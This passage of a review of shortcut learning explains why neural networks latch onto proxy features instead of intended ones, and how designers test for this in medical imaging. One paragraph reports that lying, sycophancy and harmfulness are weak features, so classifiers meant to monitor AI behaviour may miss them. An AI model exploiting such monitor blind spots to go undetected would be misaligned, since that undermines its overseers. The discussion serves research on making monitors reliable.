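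For networks with a layer of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, the same analysis does find a bias. If *a* is a feature's amplification and *μ* is the distance of its centre from zero, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *aμ*. Predictivities of 90% and 80% correspond to centres of 1.28 and 0.84, so by this formula a proxy with 80% predictivity would dominate a feature with 90% once it was 1.52 times as available. This threshold is not usable, because the derivation assumes that values cluster tightly around their centres, which would make both features almost perfectly predictive. The formula does explain how greater availability can make up for lower predictivity.

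In images, the researchers varied availability by changing size. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, and at a size ratio of 4 it did so even when that shape was less predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a common test set of land birds and waterbirds against backgrounds of land or water. The bird indicated the label in 99% of training images. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on conflict cases fell far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on conflict cases, so a designer can reduce a model's reliance on a proxy without changing any labels.

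### What happens to the feature the model doesn't use

Earlier experiments suggest that a feature's availability can be partly measured before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, passed images of coloured, textured shapes through image networks with random weights. They then trained a simple classifier, called a decoder, to recover each property from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. Colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture.

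When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images in which two of these properties matched the label perfectly, the networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, the same order as in untrained networks. Training sometimes made the less clearly represented property harder to recover than it had been from the untrained network, even though that property was fully relevant to the task. In many cases a decoder could still partly recover it. Hermann and Lampinen recommend examining untrained networks to predict which features a model might use, since this takes little computation.

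They also tested whether networks would rely more on an easy feature than on a more reliable hard one. Each input was a string of 32 binary digits. Half the string held the easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other half held the hard one, which required combining digits nonlinearly. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. In this experiment, a decoder could reliably recover the hard feature only if the network was using it, so whether an unused feature can still be recovered seems to depend on the kind of feature.

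It is also unsafe to infer that a model relies heavily on a feature because it represents that feature strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so that each had the same role. The networks learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their activations. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, divided by the easy feature, with almost no trace of the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot would have wrongly concluded that the networks ignored the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between the two features' shares of the variation but did not close it.

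### A proof that the proxy comes first

Experiments like these show which feature a network ends up using, but not why training fails to correct the choice later. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove what happens in one case from the first step to the last. Each example has *d* inputs, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or, or XOR:

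$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

Neither input alone predicts the label, because the label is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever that input's value. The third input is the proxy, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples, the conflict cases. The remaining inputs are random. A network with one hidden layer of ReLU units trains on fresh batches of these examples, using the same loss as the logistic regression above.

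Each hidden unit has a weight on the proxy and an output weight, which determines whether the unit raises or lowers the score. These two weights may start with opposite signs. In the first phase of training, which lasts only a few steps, the proxy weight takes the sign of the output weight, so every unit pushes the score towards the answer the proxy predicts.

The proxy weights then grow exponentially, because each step increases them roughly in proportion to their current size. The weights for the XOR rule also grow in proportion to their size, but the increase at each step is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, which is 100 for a network with 10,000 inputs. By the end of this phase, the network almost always outputs the value of the proxy, and most of the training run still remains.

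During the rest of training the proxy weights grow more slowly, but XOR cannot catch up. Examples in which the proxy is right also obey the XOR rule, but the logistic loss gives them less and less influence on the weights as the network classifies them correctly with growing confidence. Only the conflict cases still produce large errors, and there are too few of them for XOR to overtake the proxy.

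The theorem states that, with probability close to 1, accuracy at the end satisfies

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{majority}} \geq 1 - d^{-C} \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{minority}} \leq d^{-C}$$

for a large constant *C*. The majority consists of examples in which proxy and label agree, and the minority consists of the conflict cases. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, which is worse than guessing. The amount of data would have been enough, up to small factors, for the same kind of network to learn XOR if there had been no proxy.

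The proof requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(*d*), so conflict cases must become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. Only the last phase needs this assumption. LaBonte and Muthukumar's equation for that phase shows why:

$$\Delta w_{\text{proxy}} \approx \eta\, w_{\text{proxy}} \left(1 - \lambda - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar\gamma}}\right)$$

Here γ̄ measures how strongly the network's scores follow the proxy. If conflict cases are a fixed 10% of the data, the bracketed term reaches zero when γ̄ is about 2.2. Above that value, the errors on conflict cases outweigh the gains elsewhere, and the proxy weights shrink.

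The evidence for a fixed share of conflict cases is only preliminary. In simulations with 100 inputs and ten hidden units, several units began to learn XOR around step 500 when conflict cases were common enough, while other units continued to detect the proxy. In separate runs with 50 hidden units, again with enough conflict cases, the network eventually classified both groups correctly. LaBonte and Muthukumar also derive a formula for how long XOR takes to overtake the proxy in one simplified unit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.001, this takes 4.6 times as long with 1% conflict cases as with 10%, and about 31 times as long with 0.1% as with 10%. A designer who stops training early may therefore never see the correction, even if the data contain enough conflict cases to produce it.

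The result is also limited to one hard rule and one very easy proxy. Within that setting, it supports the assumption that networks learn proxies first, which some retraining methods rely on.

### When the intended feature is perfect and the proxy is not

A model can favor a proxy even when the intended feature is much simpler than XOR. Puli, Zhang and colleagues show this in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, where the intended feature is a single input that always equals the label. They trained a logistic regression on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each: the intended feature, a proxy that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 inputs of random noise.

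The model classified every training example correctly, and it could have done the same on new data by using just one input. Instead, when the proxy was right for only 10% of the new examples, the model's accuracy was below 40%, worse than a coin toss. It got about 90% of the new examples right where the proxy and label agreed, and about 30% where they disagreed.

Random noise made this possible. The model used the proxy for most of the training examples and memorised the conflict cases by giving weight to noise values that happened to occur in them, which does not help with new conflict cases. Without noise inputs, the model could not have memorised the training conflict cases. In the two-input example, adding even one conflict case to the training data means that the model must give *c* a positive weight to classify every example correctly, and with long enough training the proxy's share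 of the score shrinks towards zero.

Puli and colleagues use margins to explain which feature a model learns. An example's margin is *yf*, the label times the model's score, which is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident in the right answer. When a linear model can classify all its training data correctly, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.

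Relying on the proxy can require a much smaller sum of squared weights than using the intended feature. Take 20,000 training examples with only 10 conflict cases, a proxy ten times as large as the intended feature, and 10,000 noise inputs. Using the intended feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. A weight of about 0.13 on the proxy gives the 19,990 examples without a conflict a comfortable margin, and contributes 0.017 to the sum. Memorising the 10 conflict cases takes many tiny weights on the noise inputs, which add about 0.006 in total. The sum for the proxy solution is therefore about 0.02, a fiftieth as large.

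Under their more general theorem, the max-margin solution will, with high probability, rely more on the proxy than on the intended feature if fewer than a tenth of the examples are conflict cases, the proxy is large enough and there are enough noise inputs. This can happen even if the model has fewer weights than there are training examples, so it isn't simply a result of using an oversized model.

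The remedy they propose is to make margins equal instead of large. In their setting, a model that relies on the proxy has bigger margins where proxy and label agree than where they conflict. If there are more examples than inputs, the only weights that give every example the same margin are those that use the intended feature alone. They tested four losses that discourage very large margins:

- a damped loss, which multiplies each margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows;
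- a stitched loss, which is the usual loss up to a chosen margin and rises again beyond it;
- the usual loss plus a penalty of λ log(1 + *f*²);
- the usual loss plus a penalty of λ*f*², an existing method called spectral decoupling.

In the two penalties, λ sets the strength and has nothing to do with the share of conflict cases.

They tested these on three datasets and measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of label and proxy value that the model handles worst. In CelebA, the model predicts whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the proxy is gender. In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the proxy is mentions of demographic groups. They chose the training settings once with validation examples that recorded the proxy and once without that information. The ranges cover all four losses.

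| Dataset | Usual loss, proxy recorded | New losses, proxy recorded | Usual loss, proxy not recorded | New losses, proxy not recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% | 57.5% | 70.3–76.7% |
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 69.1% | 74.5–78.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% | 60.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Every new loss beat the usual one on average, but each figure comes from only two runs, and the CelebA baseline of 72.8% has a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Changing two routine settings, learning rate and weight decay, shifted the usual loss's result on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of both settings keep margins from growing, which would fit their explanation. The best new loss still misclassified about one in six examples in the worst group.

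### Bad data or a bad learner

A dataset with plenty of conflict cases would usually prevent proxy reliance. Puli and colleagues nevertheless attribute it to the learner, because their model relied on a proxy even though the training data contained a perfect feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) challenges this explanation, arguing that large margins are not the only cause.

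They analyse a linear network trained on data that form clusters, with most examples in clusters where proxy and label agree. The network's loss is the squared difference between score and label, which penalises a score for being too high as well as too low, so it does not reward large margins. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight that the trained network gives to the direction of cluster *k* is

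$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_k \lVert \mu_k \rVert^2}$$

where π is a cluster's share of the data, ‖μ‖ the distance of its centre from zero, and σ² the variance within it. Suppose every centre is at distance 1. If the variance is also 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. If the variance is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. An imbalance therefore matters a great deal when examples within a cluster vary widely, and hardly at all when they are nearly identical.

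Lim and colleagues then find that as the spectral decoupling penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those of the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. If the network uses squared error from the start, adding the penalty doesn't move its decision boundary. In a small experiment with four clusters, a nonlinear network behaved the same way.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they assume different things about the intended feature. In Puli and colleagues' data, a weight of 1 on the intended feature reproduces every label exactly, so a model trained with squared error would have learned it too. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, no linear function reproduces the labels exactly, and the best fit uses every direction that reduces the error. Controlling margins can therefore remove reliance on a proxy when the intended feature is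 exact and easy to extract, but is not guaranteed to do so when the feature is noisy.

One way to tell how much a model's reliance on a proxy comes from the data is to compare it with an ideal learner trained on the same data. If wet paving is often outside the frame, an umbrella adds real information about rain in the training photographs, and even the best possible classifier will use it. A better learner can't fix that, so the designer has to change the data or tell the training program which feature to ignore. Any reliance beyond the ideal learner's comes from the model's own learning process, and Hermann and colleagues' shortcut bias measures this excess. They found a large excess on Waterbirds.

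Better data can fix the problem even when the learner is at fault. Both theorems in which a proxy beats a perfect intended feature require conflict cases to be rare, and in the simulations the network could learn XOR when conflict cases were more common. A designer who can collect more of them therefore doesn't have to know which explanation is right.

### Ranking the features of a text

Collecting conflict cases costs money, so a designer would like to know in advance which proxies a model is likely to learn. For images, Lim and colleagues measure a feature's availability by how closely its labels align with the patterns that a particular network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the proxy's labels scored higher than the true ones. On handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, the proxy's score rose as the patch grew from 1 to 7 pixels across. But for Waterbirds and CelebA, they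 chose the proxy labels based on the trained network's errors, so those results explain what the network learned only after the fact.

In experiments published in August 2026, researchers predicted which of two matching features a language model would learn. The experiments covered 37 features that a text either has or lacks, such as being in Spanish, containing code, hedging, or lying. Each training set tied two features together. In one, every passage in the first category was Spanish code and every passage in the second was English prose. The trained classifier then sorted Spanish prose and English code, which showed that it had learned the language rather than the kind of text.

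The features could be combined in 663 pairs, and each pair could be tied together in two ways, giving 1,326 contests. Most of the work used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Other language models wrote and checked most of the passages. The author compared classifiers made by fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model until it gives the right category, with probes, which are small linear classifiers fitted to the unchanged model's activations.

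A single strength score for each feature was enough to predict most of the results. As with chess ratings, the difference between two scores predicts how decisively the classifier will follow one feature over the other. To test this, the author predicted each pair's outcome from scores estimated without that pair. The predictions correctly identified the feature the classifier favored in 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. However, strength depends on the method, and the two rankings agreed only loosely, so a ranking made with probes does not reliably predict which features fine-tuning will favor.

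For probes, a feature's strength was close to how far it shifts the model's average activations. A simplified calculation shows why. If one feature shifts the activations by a distance of 3 and the other by 1, in unrelated directions, a basic probe's score in a conflict case is proportional to 3² − 1² = 8, as in the two-input example. Fine-tuning followed this pattern less closely. It was much more sensitive to small cues, such as one odd string of characters, than their effect on the average activations would suggest.

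The strongest features included the language of a passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits throughout. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. This is a problem for classifiers trained to monitor a model's behaviour. If every example of sycophancy in the training data involves a user seeking approval, the classifier may learn to detect that kind of user and miss sycophancy towards others. With fine-tuning, all of these features were stronger in a model with 27 billion parameters, but only harmfulness was much stronger.

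To see whether conflict cases help, the author added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. This worked 69% of the time, but failed systematically once the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 units of log-odds (odds of more than 300,000 to 1). Most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours. When the author added conflict cases a few at a time, the result depended on their number, not their share of the data. That would fit the margin explanation, in which how hard it is to memorise conflict cases depends on how many there are, but in the simplified XOR analysis the share determines the outcome.

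An easier measure is to tell the model what to look for. In the experiments, the prompt described the intended feature, for example by asking the model to sort passages by how many specific figures they contain and to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned classifiers moved towards the named feature in the large majority of contests, and in the larger model this worked even for lying. Probes barely moved, because they use only the model's representation of the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but had little effect on that representation.

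Some outcomes did not fit a single ranking. A model fine-tuned on passages that were either confident and happy or hedged and sad learned mood, but when the confident passages were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same answer. The ranking was also less reliable when six features were tied together instead of two.

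The author reports that an AI system did most of the work and that nobody reviewed the code in detail. The main worry is the generated passages, of which the author checked only samples. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The measured percentages also describe an extreme case, because the two features matched perfectly in the main contests. In an ordinary dataset, a designer would have to weigh a feature's strength against how well it predicts the label, which these rankings leave out.

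## Testing whether a trained model relies on the proxy

Once a model is trained, the designer can test which feature it uses instead of having to predict it. The easiest test only regroups results the designer already has, while the most demanding can require training more than a hundred further models. Much of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where a visible object often accompanies a disease that is hard to see.

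### Splitting the existing test data

Suppose a test set has 1,000 correctly labelled cases, including 50 conflict cases. A model that relies only on the proxy gets the other 950 right and all 50 conflict cases wrong, so it scores 95% overall and 0% on the conflict cases. A second model gets the same 950 right plus 25 of the conflict cases, so it scores 97.5% overall and 50% on the conflict cases. To see how much the models differ, the designer has to record the proxy's value for every test case and calculate accuracy separately for each combination of label and proxy.

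The second model's 50% on conflict cases is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval, by the Wilson method, runs from about 37% to 63%. When a model gets half of *n* conflict cases right, the interval extends on either side by

$$\frac{1.96}{2\sqrt{n + 1.96^2}}$$

Narrowing this margin to 5 percentage points either way takes about 380 conflict cases, or a test set of 7,600 if one case in 20 is a conflict. Total reliance is easier to establish, because the interval for the model that got 0 of 50 right has an upper end of about 7%. Fifty conflict cases are therefore enough to show that a model nearly always follows the proxy, but often too few to rank two models that sometimes follow it.

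Chest drains are the standard medical example. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors may insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let it out. A drain on the X-ray therefore usually means that someone has already found the problem. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then recorded which pneumothorax cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for those without. Since 80% of the cases had drains, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who were already being treated. The model did worse on patients without drains,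 who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeats the split on CheXpert, another large collection, and reports AUCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) cites similar work by Majkowska and colleagues, in which the model's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detected) fell by 13.2% on images without tubes.

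Recent models have the same fault. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs, such as vision-language models, can use. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output to detect pneumothorax. In their data, 74% of the positive images and 11% of the negative ones showed a chest tube, so a classifier that used only the tube would have had an AUC of 0.81. The eight trained classifiers had AUCs from 0.87 to 0.96, so they must also have used other signs.

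Those other signs were not enough for the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces. With a tube in the image, the classifiers built on two of the encoders detected 97% and 96% of these cases, but without a tube none of the eight did better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped some of the encoders, raising the detection rate without a tube to 72% for one and 59% for another. Li and colleagues also trained models to outline the pneumothorax, a task in which a tube helps less because it doesn't show where the pneumothorax is. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the best model scored 0.31 on small cases without a tube and 0.25 on those with one. These results do not establish how often a complete vision-language model would make the mistake in a written answer, because the researchers trained new classifiers on top of the encoders.

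A gap between groups can have causes other than reliance on the proxy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. Size could similarly explain the results for drains if doctors put them mainly into patients with large pneumothoraces. But the comparison among small pneumothoraces largely rules this out, and drains were slightly more common in the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces in that dataset (77%) than in the largest (71%).

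Splitting the data by the proxy can also reveal that the proxy contributes to a performance gap between groups. Several studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found a significant difference when the data had their natural mix of drains, but not after the data were balanced by drain. Unequal use of drains seems to account for much of the gap, although a non-significant result doesn't prove that no gap remains.

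Public datasets seldom record the proxy, and labelling it by hand takes time. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), researchers instead trained a second model to detect drains, ran it on all the frontal X-rays in CheXpert and discarded those on which it was unsure. The drain detector had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, so some of the drain labels are probably wrong, which would usually make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Discarding uncertain images, however, may leave the most conspicuous drains, which are the easiest for a model to exploit.

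The main limit of splitting is that someone has to think of the proxy first. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to find groups automatically by clustering the pneumothorax images by the model's internal activations, then comparing a high-error cluster with a low-error one. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so a person who looked at both would probably notice the drains. The method failed on a set of bone X-rays, where the clusters barely differed in the features known to affect accuracy. Some groups also don't exist yet when the designer runs the test. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of COVID-19, where new variants and vaccination changed which groups of patients mattered.

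### Collecting conflict cases

If the existing data contain too few conflict cases, the designer can look for more, which medical researchers often do by selecting from existing records. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, for example, the researchers kept one X-ray per patient and gave priority to images that showed a pneumothorax or in which the drain and the diagnosis conflicted. Overall accuracy on such a test set means little, because conflict cases are much more common than in ordinary use, but accuracy within each group is still informative. For game-playing agents, researchers create conflict cases by moving the coin that the agent learned to reach.

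Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, used this approach to test which patient attributes a model would exploit. They built training sets from the records of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, so that in each set one attribute perfectly matched the diagnosis of heart failure. In one set, every patient with heart failure was at least 63 and every other patient was younger. They made similar sets for sex, body mass index (BMI), race and pacemakers. They then tested the models on 111 patients among whom none of these attributes was correlated with heart failure.

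A model trained on data in which sex matched the diagnosis had an AUC of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained without the correlation. On two large public collections, with pneumonia as the diagnosis, the same change lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. Matching pacemakers to heart failure caused no measurable drop, even though a model trained to detect pacemakers did so almost perfectly (AUC 0.97). Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a drop. The drop for age was not statistically significant among the 1,296 patients, but it was clear in both public collections.

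These experiments test a training method when the correlation between a patient's sex and disease is as strong as possible. They show that a network can learn to use sex in place of signs of disease, but a model trained on ordinary hospital records, where the correlation is weaker, has to be tested separately.

Jabbour and colleagues also scored the heart-failure predictions as if they were predictions of the attribute, which requires only a record of the attribute. The model trained on the sex-matched data was much better at identifying women (AUC 0.92) than heart failure (0.59). The test data must have little or no correlation between attribute and diagnosis, or a good diagnostic model will appear to predict the attribute too.

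Their remedy was to learn the features from a different diagnosis. They first trained a network on the two public collections, then on pneumonia in their own patients, where the attribute and the diagnosis were uncorrelated. They then froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data, so the network could recombine existing features but could not develop new ones for detecting the attribute. The table compares this with ordinary training of the whole network on the skewed data.

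| Attribute matched to heart failure | AUC for heart failure, ordinary training | AUC for heart failure, remedy | AUC for the attribute, ordinary training | AUC for the attribute, remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 63 or over | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Female sex | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| BMI 30 or over | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The remedy helped in every case, but much of the reliance remained. After the sex-matched training, the model's output still predicted the patient's sex better than it predicted heart failure. The method also requires a related diagnosis that doesn't share the correlation, and its advantage shrank when the researchers retrained more of the network's layers. Other retraining methods change the data or the loss instead.

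### Editing the proxy in or out

Conflict cases differ from ordinary cases in many ways besides the proxy. For example, a street full of parasols is brighter than a rainy one. An edit changes only the proxy within a single input, so the designer can attribute any change in the model's answer to the proxy.

In the two-input logistic regression with weights (3*k*, *k*), a dry street without umbrellas scores −10*k*. Adding an umbrella raises the score to 8*k* and changes the answer from "dry" to "rain". Adding wet paving instead raises the score only to −8*k*, so the answer stays "dry".

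Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this kind of edit into a measure they call the spurious score. They took images that had no proxy and that the model did not assign to class *j*, the class that went with the proxy in training. They then added the proxy and counted how often the answer changed to *j*:

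$$\text{score} = P\big(\hat{y}(x_{\text{with proxy}}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

In one experiment, the proxy was a hospital tag pasted onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. The researchers classed a model as relying on a proxy if it scored above 0.85 for that proxy, and as free of proxies if it scored below 0.1 for every proxy they tested.

An edit can mislead if it leaves traces. A pasted umbrella may have unnaturally sharp edges, and the model may respond to those. The designer can check for this by pasting in an irrelevant object of the same size. Removing a drain is harder than adding one, because the editor has to fill in the tissue behind it. Some proxies can't be edited cleanly. For example, a model may judge a patient's age from bone density, which is visible across the whole X-ray.

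Researchers can also edit the training images to control how easy a proxy is to learn. Jabbour and colleagues had to select different patients for each attribute when they built their skewed training sets, which could have affected the results. They therefore ran another experiment in which the patients stayed the same and the proxy was a slight blur whose strength depended on the diagnosis. They used three pairs of blurs, which a network could tell apart with AUCs of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.98. Without the correlation between blur and diagnosis, the AUC for heart failure was 0.82. With it, ordinary training gave 0.62 for the hardest pair to distinguish and 0.51 and 0.53 for the others, close to guessing. The remedy restored the AUC to 0.82 for the hardest pair but was least effective for the easiest, where the AUC reached only 0.69.

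### Testing at a new site

Testing a model at a new site can reveal proxies that nobody thought to record or edit, as long as their link to the diagnosis differs there. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, a pneumonia model that learned to identify hospitals. The model was trained on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those systems but only 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

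Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. Hiding the metal token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

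The researchers then varied the correlation between hospital system and pneumonia, drawing 10,000 patients from each system and keeping the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai (9.9% of its patients, against 0.1% at NIH), the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the same systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. A developer who tested only on images from the training hospitals would therefore have preferred the model that did worse in Indiana.

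In this case, testing the model on each hospital's images separately would have given the warning without a third hospital. The original model's AUC fell from 0.931 on the combined images to 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, because recognising the hospital doesn't help to rank patients within it.

A drop in a model's score at a new site doesn't identify its cause. Zech and colleagues note that their software labelled Mount Sinai images as pneumonia more readily than the other two systems did, so the same image could have different labels at different sites. This could lower a model's score even if the model used only signs of disease. The Indiana data also contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, and the confidence interval for the 0.815 ran from 0.745 to 0.885. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof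 and colleagues (2021) again found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones, this time for COVID-19. They suggest that the models may have used differences between X-ray machines or in how patients were positioned.

A model that does well at a new site may still rely on the proxy. Hospitals everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, so a model that detects drains may do well at each of them and still fail in an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. Zech and colleagues give this example. A new site is a useful test only if the proxy's link to the disease is different there, which distance alone doesn't guarantee.

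### Encoding a proxy without using it

A designer can also look for the proxy inside the model by training a probe to predict it from the activations. If the probe predicts it accurately, the network encodes the proxy, but the final layer may still give that information no weight.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model uses an attribute or only encodes it, by changing how strongly the model encodes the attribute and measuring what else changes. In the main experiment, the models were trained to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and the attribute was the patient's age. The models weren't trained to detect age, but a simple predictor could estimate it from their activations with an average error of 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age every time and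 6.4 years for a network trained specifically to predict age.

The researchers gave the network a second output that predicted age. They multiplied its training signal by a positive number to make the shared layers encode age more strongly, or by a negative number to make them encode it less. They trained 125 models, using 25 multipliers with five random starts each. They measured how strongly each model encoded age and how much its error rates changed with the patient's age, which was their measure of unfairness. If the models use age as a shortcut, the ones that encode it less should also be fairer.

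They first tried the method on effusion data in which they had deliberately strengthened or removed the correlation between age and disease. They later applied it to a model that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. In the table, a negative correlation means that models that predicted age less accurately, and hence encoded it more weakly, were fairer.

| Task and training data | Correlation between age error and unfairness | p-value |
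|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, 11-year age gap between patients with and without it | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages matched | 0.116 | 0.22 |
| Acne, original data | −0.177 | 0.075 |

The effusion results also show why decoding a feature from a model doesn't prove that the model relies on it. Brown and colleagues compared models that encoded age about equally, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age in models trained on matched ages, and by 47% per decade in those trained on the data with the age gap.

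The acne result is less clear. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. The researchers concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause, because the correlation (−0.177) was not significant. But it is not much weaker than the −0.224 they counted as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, so a slightly larger experiment might have changed their conclusion.

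The method detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure how much harm it does, and it requires a record of the attribute for each patient. Because the method tests a family of retrained models, a hospital that has bought a finished model can't use it without the means to retrain. But retraining can produce a better model. When the researchers tested whether a model that detects enlarged hearts relied on race, they found a shortcut, and some of the retrained models were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

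### Explanations and proxies nobody suspected

Splits, edits and probes generally test for a proxy that someone already suspects. Many developers hope explanation methods will reveal proxies they haven't suspected. Saliency maps, the most familiar of these methods, highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. Concept methods measure how much the answer depends on an idea, such as stripes, that the user specifies with examples. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced an answer.

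Adebayo and colleagues tested all of these methods on models that they had already confirmed, with their edit test, relied on a proxy. The models judged bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds, and the proxies were a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. When an image contained the tag and the model relied on it, saliency maps highlighted the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, which has no definite outline. The hospital clues in the pneumonia images would probably be hard to detect for the same reason. If a map highlighted most of an X-ray, a reader couldn't tell from it that the model was relying on the hospital.

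Saliency maps also gave false positives. When the researchers added the tag to an image, the maps often highlighted it even for a model that ignored tags. For dog breeds, one type of map was slightly closer to the ideal map of tag reliance when the model ignored the tag (a similarity of 0.76, where 1 is identical) than when the model relied on it (0.71).

To test unsuspected proxies, they gave ordinary images without the proxy to an affected model and a clean one, and compared the explanations. They concluded that the explanations would not alert a user. Their results for saliency maps support this less firmly than they suggest, because three of the four types of map had similarities between 0.32 and 0.42, which they count as weak, so the two models' maps did differ. In practice, though, a developer has no clean model to compare with and would not know which differences mattered. *Explainer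 Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure this and concludes, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may detect unknown proxies.

A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, gives more direct evidence about users. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and only some were told that it might rely on a proxy. Among those who weren't told, the median rating for a model that relied on a proxy was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, so explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Training-point rankings did not help them tell the affected model from a clean one, which also received a 3. Among participants who had been warned, only those using the concept method rejected the affected model, with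 a median rating of 2.

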